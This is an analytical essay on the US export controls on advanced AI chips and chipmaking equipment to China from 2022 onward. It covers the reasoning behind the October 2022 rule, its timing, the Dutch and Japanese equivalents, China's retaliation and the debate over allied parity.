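### A scalpel, a yard and a lead

Biden's instructions could support officials arguing for either a longer or a shorter list. Former officials told The Wire China that he urged them to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical" with the chip controls. Four people who knew of his instructions said he told officials to "Go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China. These instructions could be consistent if he wanted an aggressive strategy built from narrow measures.

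On 16 September 2022, Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In the same speech, he called export controls a potential "new strategic asset" that could wear down an adversary's battlefield capabilities (Steinfeld 2025). Less than four weeks later, he described the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small set of technologies.

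Officials wanted the largest possible lead because AI developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. If a chip two generations old does a quarter as many calculations per second as the newest one, four old chips match one new chip in raw speed, though they use more electricity and need more connections between them. Officials expected China to find ways around those drawbacks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Selling China only older chips would therefore not keep it far behind for long.

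If the limit on the chips China may buy stays fixed while the best chips double in performance every two years, the ratio of the best chip's performance to the limit doubles in two years and quadruples in four. Under the old policy, the limit would have risen too. When asked at the CNAS event whether the limit would move as technology advanced, Estevez said he expected it to stay where it was.

In 2026 The Wire China asked Sullivan how the two phrases fitted together, since they seemed quite different. He answered that the yard was small because it held only a few high-end technologies with national security uses. The remark about the lead concerned computing power, which he and his colleagues already believed was central to AI. "This was not a broad-based technology denial regime," he said, and China could still buy many kinds of chips for games, electronics and other commercial purposes.

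His answer is logically consistent. One phrase describes how many technologies to control, and the other describes how far behind to keep China in each. A government can do both by severely restricting very few products.

Because officials wanted the largest possible lead, they kept widening the controls. The controls had to cover equipment and its parts as well as chips. Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries, so officials began to think about data centres abroad. One former official compared the result to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". A fixed performance limit also covers more products over time, because ordinary chips improve until they reach it. The October 2023 rule already covered some high-performance gaming chips, even though Sullivan gave games as an example of a permitted use.

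A short list can also affect much of an economy when the products on it have as many uses as AI chips. Another former senior official told Carnegie that "small yard, high fence" meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration."

Paul Triolo, who works for a consultancy that advises companies on China, goes further in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* and calls Sullivan's formulas somewhat contradictory. He argues that officials described so many fields as vital to national security, from chips to biotechnology and green technology, that the yard came to cover entire supply chains. He partly confuses the fields officials called important with those they restricted, since the chip rules did not cover wind turbines. He is more persuasive on equipment, pointing out that nobody in the industry considered 14 or 16 nanometres cutting-edge in 2022.

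### Estevez's checklist

Estevez told The Wire China that before each major control, officials asked what they wanted to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it and whether they could enforce it. They also considered the effect on industry, the need for allies and the adversary's likely retaliation.

He says the aim is to slow the development of AI for military use in China, but the rule also stops civilian buyers. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether officials had weighed the harm to China's economy, which might exceed the harm to its armed forces. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but national security would override it. His checklist includes a question about industry but none about Chinese civilians.

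The ban's success depended partly on whether China could buy the same products elsewhere. In 2022, China had few other sources for the most powerful AI chips. Estevez said that only American companies made the roughly 11 kinds of machine on the new control list, but he conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop their own versions. The rule also restricted parts for building such machines, to stop China from copying the ones it could no longer buy. Estevez expected the controls to delay China, and he says that a control loses its purpose once China can make an equally good product.

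Enforcement was the weakest point. BIS had about 200 agents in 2022 and one export control officer in Beijing. Estevez insisted that this officer could call on American intelligence agencies, the FBI and allied governments. But he has since acknowledged that the bureau has too few agents to stop a chip made outside the United States from going legally to one country and then illegally to China. He thinks smuggling brings in too few chips to matter much and worries more about Chinese companies renting computing power in foreign data centres. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the policy, though he never heard anyone make it, was that the government could write the rules but not enforce them. He rejects that argument but calls BIS "chronically underfunded".

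Estevez said in October 2022 that no company had told him the rule would ruin it, but officials interviewed for the Carnegie paper remember "withering" opposition from companies. BIS issued a temporary general licence because it knew the rule would disrupt some supply chains in ways it had not foreseen. Triolo says the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls. Estevez says officials considered lost revenue and research funding, and former White House officials say they studied the possible damage closely, but none of them has described a calculation weighing expected losses against expected gains.

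The question about allies mattered mainly for equipment. That part of the plan needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and neither government had yet agreed.

### Planning for retaliation

The last question on the checklist was how China would respond. Former White House officials told WIRED they had wondered whether Beijing would punish a famous American company such as Apple or cut off supplies of critical minerals. They also asked what Washington could do if the retaliation was severe. The intelligence agencies estimated which responses were likely, but according to Estevez, nobody said China would definitely take any particular step.

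Sullivan responded by limiting the provocation. He told The Wire China that the "small yard" was partly meant to show Beijing that the United States could do much more but was choosing not to, so China should be careful about how sharply it hit back. Estevez made the same point in public in October 2022, when he said he hoped China would take into account how targeted the rule was.

At first this seemed to work. China criticised the rule but did little immediately, though the Communist Party congress that month may also have kept its leaders busy. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. Sullivan calls those restrictions "quite manageable".

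The more serious response came in April 2025, when China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets made from them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on these materials, and China dominates the supply. Estevez says Beijing was responding to President Trump's tariffs. He argues that it would have acted earlier if the chip controls had been the reason. Triolo blames the controls, arguing that their cumulative effect led Beijing to prepare a serious licensing system of its own from 2022.

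The timing supports Estevez on the immediate cause, since China acted two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. But Estevez also says that China "learned the playbook of chokepoints" by watching the United States. China's next step also suggests that tariffs weren't the only cause. In October 2025, it expanded its rare earth controls right after the Trump administration tightened export controls by extending the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those already on it. Estevez had considered that extension and decided against it.

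Sullivan admits that the Biden administration left the United States exposed to the risk that China would use rare earths as a weapon. The administration knew of the risk and took steps to reduce it, but "we did not move fast enough or ambitiously enough," he told The Wire China. He gave ChinaTalk two reasons: the government had little experience of intervening in such markets, and when it supported new producers, China drove down prices or put a processing plant out of business.

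He also said that if China had cut off rare earths the day after the October 2022 rule, he would have told the government to "drop everything" and launched an emergency programme like the one that produced Covid-19 vaccines. That would have taken time, and the United States had no adequate substitute for China's rare earths in the meantime. The administration therefore depended largely on Beijing choosing not to use the worst form of retaliation.

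## Why the rule came out in October 2022, before the allies agreed

By the summer of 2022, Biden had approved the controls in principle and BIS was drafting the rule. The Netherlands and Japan had still not agreed to restrict their own equipment makers, although White House officials had been raising the subject with both governments since Biden took office, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). The administration chose to act first and hope the allies followed, rather than keep negotiating.

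### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

Nvidia's production schedule set the nearest deadline. The company was preparing for full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it, The Wire China reports. An export control stops future shipments but can't recover chips that have already arrived. A delay of a few months could have let Chinese companies stockpile chips they would use for years.

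Officials also remembered that Huawei had stockpiled during the notice period before the 2020 rule took effect. Peter Harrell, a former NSC senior director for international economics who helped to write the October 2022 rule, said the "tactical lesson" was "that you need the element of surprise." He was interviewed for Alex W. Palmer's 2023 article in The New York Times Magazine. The New York Times reported that the administration spent months discussing its plans with the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean, Israeli and British governments. Such long negotiations made surprise harder because any of these governments could have revealed the details.

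China's chipmaking was still constrained but improving. SMIC began mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel, according to CSIS. But Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, a research note from autumn 2022, mentions reports that SMIC was already making some chips below 10 nanometres on older DUV machines. It cautions that making prototypes is very different from producing at scale. CSIS also found that Chinese companies expected controls and were therefore buying far more equipment than market demand could explain. More months of talks with the allies would have let them buy more.

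Rasser and Wolf describe, but reject, a case for waiting that had nothing to do with the allies. The computing power used to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months. At that rate a new model would need roughly five times as much after two years, so a cutoff would hurt China more later than in 2022. Rasser and Wolf reply that nobody can forecast a secretive rival's progress well enough to pick the best moment. They add that researchers might find ways to train models with less computing power, or that Chinese developers might rent it abroad. But the possibility of renting also weakens their own case, because it would make a chip ban less effective at any date, and no American or allied rule then stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in a foreign data centre for ordinary commercial work.

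The stronger reason to wait was foreign competition in equipment. Only American companies then made the machines on the new control list, but Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International (a different firm from ASML) could develop substitutes within months, and that Chinese factories might have them as early as 2023. American suppliers would then have lost the sales, and the controls would have achieved little. Raimondo said after the rule came out that an agreement with the allies might take up to nine months, so the plan depended on reaching one before the Japanese and Dutch companies developed substitutes.

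### August: Taiwan and the letters

Estevez told both houses of Congress in July 2022 that he was reviewing policy on China. On 2 August, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. In the week after she left, China sent almost 200 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone and more than a dozen warships around the Taiwan Strait, and fired missiles into the surrounding waters.

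A former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls, and that "steps that were well under way became all the more urgent." The official also said that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises, and the dates support this. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, and American executives heard about it that spring.

It is harder to tell whether the exercises sped anything up. The first letter went out 24 days after Pelosi's visit, but the H100's launch was also weeks away and would explain the haste. The former official probably didn't invent the mood in hindsight, since The New York Times reported in October 2022 that officials were increasingly concerned about an invasion. Concern about Taiwan may have made colleagues quicker to agree, but neither article names a step that officials brought forward because of the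 exercises.

On 26 August the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a securities filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips that roughly matched the A100 in both processing speed and connection speed to other chips, according to the longer extract in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. AMD had to stop sending China its top AI chip, the MI250, but could keep selling the older MI100.

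The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) notes that BIS rarely uses such letters. This one relied on a provision that lets BIS require a licence where goods might reach a military user, so the government did not have to show that any particular Chinese customer was military.

Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 6.5 per cent in after-hours trading and AMD's fell 3.7 per cent. Nvidia also needed a licence to export the technology for developing the covered chips, and it warned that this could delay completion of the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Officials may not have intended the letter to have this effect. The government quickly granted some relief, and by 31 August it had allowed Nvidia to export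 A100s in support of American customers until March 2023 and to ship both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

### September: half a policy in public

The letters let officials stop the H100 before the rule was ready, but they also made part of the policy public before the government had announced anything. Critics argued that Chinese buyers would now turn to Chinese chip designers, who had struggled to win customers while Nvidia held an estimated 95 per cent of the market, and that the new revenue would help those designers catch up. CSIS said this reasoning was sound if the letters were the whole policy, but that industry experts had been waiting for the rest.

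More of the plan leaked on 11 September, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Department meant to formalise its restrictions on Nvidia, AMD and three equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The equipment makers would need licences to sell China machines for making logic chips below 14 nanometres. Some companies already knew of the plan. Estevez later said that many of them "had a regulatory regime around this" before the rule appeared. On 16 September, Sullivan publicly explained the reasoning in a speech that called for the largest possible lead. BIS released the rule on 7 October.

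At the CNAS event that month, the host, Martijn Rasser, asked Estevez why the administration had not given the talks with the Dutch and Japanese more time. "The timing just worked out, frankly," Estevez replied. The rule was ready, and officials decided to issue it.

The H100 was probably only part of the reason. It explains the August letters better than the October rule, because by October Nvidia already needed a licence to sell the chip to China. After the letters and the leak, Chinese factories had good reason to expect that they would soon lose access to American machines, which they could still buy. Each week of delay gave them more time to buy them, so the administration had a strong reason to publish the rest of the plan quickly.

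Others suspected politics. Rhodium Group wrote that the White House wanted to get ahead of the Republicans on China before the November midterm elections and was fitting ambitious policies into a short timetable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether the rule had to come so close to the Chinese Communist Party's congress, when it might embarrass Beijing, or while China's economy was faltering. The elections may have discouraged delay, but neither organisation offers inside evidence that they did. Nor can the elections explain why the plan existed, since it was already more than a year old.

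### What the rule did

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in three steps. Its provisions differed in how far they applied outside the United States.

| Provision | In force from | Does it cover foreign-made goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and supplies for advanced factories | 7 October 2022 | Only those already under US export law |
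| Support by "US persons" | 12 October 2022 | Yes, when an American ships, arranges or services them |
| AI chips and computers containing them | 21 October 2022 | Yes, under a new foreign direct product rule |
| Supercomputers | 21 October 2022 | Yes, under a new foreign direct product rule |
| 28 organisations already on the Entity List | 21 October 2022 | Yes, under a widened foreign direct product rule |

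The AI chip controls required exporters to get a licence before sending China any chip above set levels of processing and connection speed, or any computer containing one. BIS applied a presumption of denial. It made no exception for American companies running data centres in China.

Under the provision, a Chinese company that had used American software to design an advanced AI chip also needed a licence to send the production technology abroad. Estevez explained at the CNAS event that the company therefore could not have TSMC make the chip and sell it back.

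**Supercomputers.** A Chinese buyer could try to avoid the chip limit by linking many weaker chips together. So the rule also required a licence for many less powerful chips and computers if the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 quadrillion calculations per second at 64-bit precision, or 200 quadrillion at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and three metres high.

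The 28 organisations included seven national supercomputing centres, several universities, the chip designer Phytium and the surveillance companies SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua. BIS had listed them all between 2015 and 2021, and selling them anything covered by US export law already required a licence. The rule extended that law to many more foreign-made products when these organisations were the customers. BIS explained that companies make many supercomputer parts outside the United States with American technology, so ordinary controls would not cover them.

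**Equipment and factories.** BIS added certain machines for making advanced logic chips to its control list, so exporters needed a licence to send them anywhere in China. A second provision covered any item under US export law, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help develop or make chips at an advanced Chinese factory.

"Advanced" chips were logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers, and working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below. An American company could therefore sell many older machines to a factory making 28-nanometre chips but needed a licence to sell the same machines to SMIC's 14-nanometre plant. If the company couldn't find out what a factory made, it needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

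Rasser and Wolf point out that the restriction on parts for building chipmaking machines had a gap, because Chinese toolmakers could still get foreign-made parts from outside the United States.

The most unusual provision covered support by "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, wherever they worked. They now needed a licence to ship foreign-made goods to an advanced Chinese chip factory, arrange such a shipment or service the goods. An American engineer working for a Dutch company in Shanghai could therefore break US law by repairing a Dutch machine without a licence.

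The Export Control Reform Act already let the government control what Americans do to support nuclear weapons and missiles, but generally only if they knew they were helping. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made this hard to know. It therefore declared that supporting an advanced chip factory could amount to supporting such weapons, even if the person providing the support couldn't tell where the chips would end up. Wolf called this "really quite creative and novel" in a ChinaTalk interview that weekend, published as Schneider's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*.

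BIS softened the rule in two ways. Goods already in transit on 7 October could complete the journey if they arrived within a month. A temporary general licence also let companies headquartered outside China keep assembling and testing the restricted chips in China until 7 April 2023, provided the final customers were elsewhere.

### Publishing without consultation

BIS could have treated the new items as "emerging and foundational" technologies, a category Congress created in 2018, but that part of the law requires public notice and comment. BIS wrote in the rule that the need to counter China's actions was too urgent for that, so it used its other powers. This let it issue an interim final rule and take comments until 12 December.

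The rule was only a partial surprise, since allied governments and many executives knew of the plan and Chinese companies had been stocking up on equipment for some time. Its form helped preserve surprise mainly about details that nobody outside government could have prepared for, such as the exact limits on factories. BIS could allow two weeks before the chip provisions took effect because the letters had already restricted Nvidia and AMD.

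The lack of consultation caused the most trouble with the provision on US persons, which took effect on 12 October. BIS held its public briefing the next day, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022). Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that Americans working in China's chip industry were in immediate danger of breaking the law. ASML and Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, took their American staff off the affected work.

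Three weeks after the rule came out, Estevez was still explaining whom he had meant it to cover. He told the CNAS audience that he wanted to cover people who made decisions or worked on the production lines, and "was not trying to go after the billing clerk." When someone asked about sales and legal services, he said BIS was still "working through where our real lines are" and would publish guidance. He had no figure for how many people had left their jobs.

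The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had expected the rule to bring in about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, including just five under the US-persons provision. The low figure may have been realistic, since few people apply when they expect a refusal. But it was only an estimate of BIS's paperwork and didn't include people who would simply stop working. A comment period would probably have revealed the problem, but it would also have warned everyone affected.

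### The argument over acting alone

The United States could act alone on chips much more easily than on equipment. The foreign direct product rule bound foundries in Taiwan whether or not their government approved. According to Palmer, though, Taiwan agreed to the chip controls as soon as Washington announced them. The equipment controls did not cover most Dutch and Japanese machines. Estevez said he wanted to be "judicious" with the foreign direct product rule, which allies might resent.

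He defended going first as a way of winning the allies over. In the talks, he said, they had kept telling Washington to show that it also had "skin in the game". He called the restrictions on American companies "a down payment". The argument has some logic, because as long as Applied Materials and Lam Research could sell freely to China, the Dutch and Japanese governments had reason to fear that their own companies would lose customers to American ones if they imposed controls.

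Estevez also said that some governments preferred the United States to be "the bad guy". Other officials told The New York Times that certain allies wanted similar controls but feared Chinese retaliation, so the United States did the hard part for them by issuing its own rules. These are American accounts of what allies said in private. ASML publicly criticised the restrictions, and a Tokyo Electron executive had told investors in August that the company was "very concerned" about the effect on its Chinese customers.

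Jessica Chen Weiss, a Cornell professor who had recently worked at the State Department, objected that measures that set the United States against its allies would be less effective and would make it harder to recruit a broad coalition to deter Beijing. China's foreign ministry tried to exploit this division, promising to work with other countries "to oppose unilateralism". Emily Kilcrease of CNAS reminded Estevez that applying American law abroad had caused friction with allies before. She also thought it was unclear whether the allies would follow, according to *US Tries to Enlist Allies in Assault on China's Chip Industry* (Sevastopulo and Inagaki, 2022).

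Wolf's objection was more practical. He told Schneider that throughout his more than 30 years of work on export controls, those that countries adopted together had tended to work better than those one country adopted alone. A foreign company can try to escape US law by removing American parts from its products. Some parts would take years to replace, he said, but others could be "swapped out immediately". Wolf's law firm represented many of the affected companies, which had a commercial interest in seeing their foreign competitors restricted too. But Wolf also praised the rule, and two months later he and Rasser judged that the administration had been right to act when it did, particularly if the allies soon joined.

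Estevez answered that the incentive to remove American parts would disappear once allied governments adopted similar rules. That is a reason to want an agreement, but the incentive would remain if the allies never agreed.

Earlier American controls give some grounds for worry. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* reports that the United States banned exports of strong encryption software until 1999, and foreign companies began to displace American ones. When Washington tried to restrict China's access to powerful processors in the early 2000s, one result was that China tried harder to build its own chip industry. The processor case is the closer comparison. The encryption case is a weak one, because programmers in many countries can write such software, while very few companies can build advanced chipmaking machines.

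CSIS's *Export Control* adds that lost sales could leave American companies with less money for their next generation of products. It also warns that some restricted technology gets past the controls, particularly when other countries cooperate reluctantly.

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of their own equipment. The Wire China reports that the talks sped up after the October rule, as Estevez had predicted. Acting first may be the reason, although the talks were nearly two years old and might have succeeded anyway. The agreement greatly reduced the biggest risk of acting alone, which was that those countries would go on selling as before. In Palmer's judgement, that would have made the controls nearly useless. The agreement did less to answer Weiss, because governments that join under pressure may do as little as they can.

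## Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

A factory can't make advanced chips if it lacks any essential machine, such as the right lithography, etching or inspection machine. One country can therefore stop a factory on its own, but only while its companies are the sole source of one of these machines. A legal commentary on JD Supra suggested that the American measures could have affected China's chip industry for a decade, but that Dutch and Japanese suppliers might have helped it recover within a couple of years.

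The chip controls depended much less on other governments than the equipment controls did, because the foreign direct product rule already partly covered Taiwan and South Korea, as CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* notes. BIS could have applied the same rule to Dutch and Japanese machines, but it chose to negotiate first.

### From secure calls to Blair House

Sullivan discussed the equipment controls with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts on secure calls during 2022. Both governments were reluctant at first. Biden hosted the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on January 13, 2023, and Rutte on January 17.

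That month Sullivan also hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts at Blair House, the government's guest house. He gave them a piece of white fabric with three arrows stitched together on it, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. Accounts differ on whether he met them together or separately. The Wire China reports separate meetings, which would have given Sullivan more control over what each government learned about the other's position. By the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow the American lead, and each then wrote rules under its own law.

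### The national rules

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan announced | 8 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
| Final text published | 30 June 2023 | 23 May 2023 |
| In force | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Equipment | Advanced DUV lithography, three kinds of deposition machine, protective films for EUV lithography and the machines that make them | 23 items: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for cleaning, 3 for etching, 1 for heat treatment, 1 for inspection |
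| Destinations | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions |

The Dutch order, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), also covers software, technology and specially designed parts for the listed machines. Officials expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. Very few Dutch companies make this equipment, and the order affected only a small part of what they sell.

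The lithography entry shows how narrow the order was. A DUV machine needs a licence only if it meets two tests. The first concerns the smallest feature that it can print, calculated as follows:

0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The order covers machines for which a formula based on the light's wavelength and the lens's numerical aperture gives 45 nanometres or less. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and, with 193-nanometre light, gives a result of about 36 nanometres. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nanometres, so the order does not cover it.

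The second test is overlay, which measures how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The order covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Accuracy matters because a factory using DUV light must expose the same layer several times to print very fine circuits, and small misalignments ruin the chip. In a statement reprinted by TechPowerUp, ASML said that the order covered only its NXT:2000i model and later immersion systems. Older immersion machines could also print small enough features, but the overlay limit excluded them from the order. SMIC was reportedly already using DUV light for some chips below 10 nanometres, so it mattered which models China could still buy.

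Japan's list covered more steps of chipmaking. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* breaks the list down by category. Exports to China need an individual permit from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

Both governments gave months of notice. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said this would give companies "the time they need to adapt to the new rules" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). It also gave Chinese buyers time to place orders before the rules took effect. BIS had issued its own rule without consultation largely to prevent this.

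### What the two governments wanted and feared

Each government presented the rules as its own security policy. Schreinemacher said the Netherlands had acted "on national security grounds", and her ministry called the measure "country-neutral". The order mentions advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction but does not name China or the United States.

The Dutch also had a legal reason to put it this way. Under EU law, a member country can require licences for dual-use goods that are not on the common EU list, but only for reasons of public security or human rights. An order that cited a promise to Washington would have had a weaker legal basis.

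Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, gave similar reasons when he announced the draft. He wanted to prevent military use of advanced chips and to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement under which more than 40 countries coordinate their control lists. He also said Japan had taken account of other countries' recent controls. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control, wrote in its briefing *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) that the rules would apply to all destinations. It also saw the draft as a first step towards the cooperation with like-minded countries that a government committee had recommended in June 2021, more than a year before the American rule.

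Japan had some interest of its own in the controls, but Washington strongly influenced their timing and which machines they covered. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use. He added that "it is obvious that we are following American footsteps."

The most obvious cost was lost sales. A reporter told Nishimura in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) that China was the largest overseas market for Japanese chipmaking equipment in fiscal 2021, with 33 per cent of sales. Suzuki called China "the golden market" and summed up Tokyo's reasoning as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States." Tokyo Electron had told investors in August 2022 that it was very concerned about its Chinese customers.

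ASML had criticised the American restrictions, but after seeing the Dutch plan it said in *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect a material effect on its financial outlook. This milder response suggests that the Dutch government had protected most of the company's business.

Both countries also had to consider how China would respond. In May 2023 China's commerce ministry called Japan's rules an abuse of export controls and urged Tokyo to drop them at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). In July the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) described China's new controls on two minerals used in chipmaking as potentially related to the Dutch order. Beijing had less to object to formally because the Dutch and Japanese rules used country-neutral wording, but it still protested to Tokyo.

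### Tools, buyers and repairs

The three governments still disagreed about which machines to control, which Chinese companies to cut off and whether engineers could service machines already in China. The Wire China reports that the American rules were stricter on all three points.

The countries' lists of controlled chipmaking equipment did not match, and the American controls also covered equipment for advanced memory chips. An American company applying for a license to supply an advanced Chinese-owned factory faced a presumption of denial, while the Dutch judged applications case by case. A machine on both the American and Dutch lists could therefore still be easier to sell from the Netherlands.

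The Dutch and Japanese rules applied to particular machines. The American rules also depended on the customer, and covered even ordinary machines if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. A Japanese company could generally sell the same factory any machine that was not among Japan's 23 controlled items. The American Entity List widened the difference, because neither ally had an equivalent list of Chinese chip companies.

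Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing can reduce a factory's output even if it has stockpiled machines. American citizens and companies could not service equipment at advanced Chinese factories without a licence. The Dutch order required licences for parts, software and technology for the listed machines, but did not separately ban servicing. In March 2024, *U.S. will 'do whatever it takes' to curb China's access* (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024) still described some repairs by Dutch and Japanese engineers, and the flow of spare parts, as gaps in the controls.

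Estevez told The Wire China that there was a rationale for letting companies keep "eyes on their equipment". He cared more about stopping major repairs than routine servicing, "which the Chinese can do on their own". Asked whether the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to halt major repairs, he said, "We put controls on major repairs, yes," and added that "we" meant everyone working on export controls. He did not say when these controls began or how the governments distinguished a major repair from a routine one.

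### The pressure on allies and the exemptions

Raimondo became more involved in the talks after the Dutch and Japanese trade ministers took over from their countries' security officials. "She was very willing to pressure them, threaten them," a person familiar with the negotiations told The Wire China. Publicly, she said that if she set rules for American companies, she had to make sure that China couldn't buy the same products from Japan, South Korea or Europe.

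Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters in Manila in March 2024 that the United States would "do whatever it takes", including expanding its controls. Calonzo and Heijmans reported that Washington was also pressing Germany and South Korea. Germany mattered partly because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

Estevez travelled widely for the negotiations but describes his approach as more cautious. He worried about harming other business between the governments and asked himself, "How hard can I push now without breaking something else, somewhere else?" Japan, for example, hosts the US Navy's Seventh Fleet.

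During the talks, the allies faced the threat that Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to their equipment. Estevez says it "was always a tool that we could use. They knew we could use it." When The Wire China asked whether he meant Japan and the Netherlands, he answered, "Well, whoever we negotiated with." He confirms the threat but does not say who made it or when.

The Dutch extended their rules while this pressure continued, requiring licences for more DUV machines from 7 September 2024. Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher, said advances in technology had increased the security risks. Her ministry stressed that "this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

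In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. On 15 January 2025 the Dutch government published another extension of its own rules, which took effect on 1 April (Staatscourant, 2025).

The dates suggest that the allies tightened their controls in exchange for Washington letting them run their own licensing. The United States had made a similar offer over Russia, when it exempted countries that adopted comparable rules. But the exemption did not require complete alignment. The Wire China reports that the Dutch and Japanese strengthened their controls less than the United States wanted. Washington accepted that in return for rules both governments were willing to administer.

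### How close the allies came to parity

When The Wire China told Estevez in 2026 that the rules had always been harsher for American companies, he replied, "I think we achieved close to parity," but conceded that American companies were at a disadvantage in some places.

Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, had described the position very differently while he was still in office. In a letter to him of 13 August 2024, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they said that American controls still differed from those of Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands in their restrictions on particular buyers and uses, their approach to licensing, their list of machines, and their controls on memory. They praised BIS for working to align the list of machines but said the others had done little to limit allied companies' business in China.

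The letter's clearest example involved Lam Research. Before 2022 Lam was the world's only supplier of certain machines for etching memory chips. Late that year it had to abandon its machines at the factory of the Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC. Tokyo Electron, which also worked there, developed similar technology "in an extremely short timeframe" and replaced Lam in the Chinese market, according to the letter. Rasser and Wolf had warned of this in 2022. The letter also relays KLA's claim that Tokyo Electron had taken over the world market for a type of EUV inspection technology that KLA once dominated.

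The letter says that ASML's revenue rose 35 per cent between 2022 and 2023 because its revenue in China rose 161 per cent. This is weaker evidence that American companies lost business. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which Applied Materials, Lam and KLA don't compete with, so most of its gain was not business they lost. The Dutch order also took effect only in September 2023, so most of the increase came from sales to China before the order applied, including machines that Chinese factories were stockpiling.

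Lofgren and Padilla had a local interest in the dispute, since Lam and KLA are based in California. They wanted BIS to pause further unilateral controls and put more pressure on allies, and said they would support tariffs on competing foreign equipment if necessary. But they did not ask BIS to let American companies return to the Chinese market.

The letter came before the Dutch extensions of September 2024 and January 2025, so it can't disprove a claim about what Estevez had achieved by the end of his term. In 2026 China still provided about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the rules were equal, because it includes sales of both unrestricted and licensed machines and depends on how much ASML sells elsewhere.

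The differences over buyers and repairs outlasted the Biden administration. The best evidence is a bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Congress would not need to ban this if the Dutch government already did. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Ricketts's office, also lists loopholes for particular companies among the problems the bill would fix.

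Estevez's claim is most convincing for the lists of machines, where the allies moved several times towards the American position, and much less convincing for the other two issues. His point that Chinese engineers can do routine maintenance themselves may explain why he accepted a difference, but the difference remains.

### Negotiation or a blanket rule

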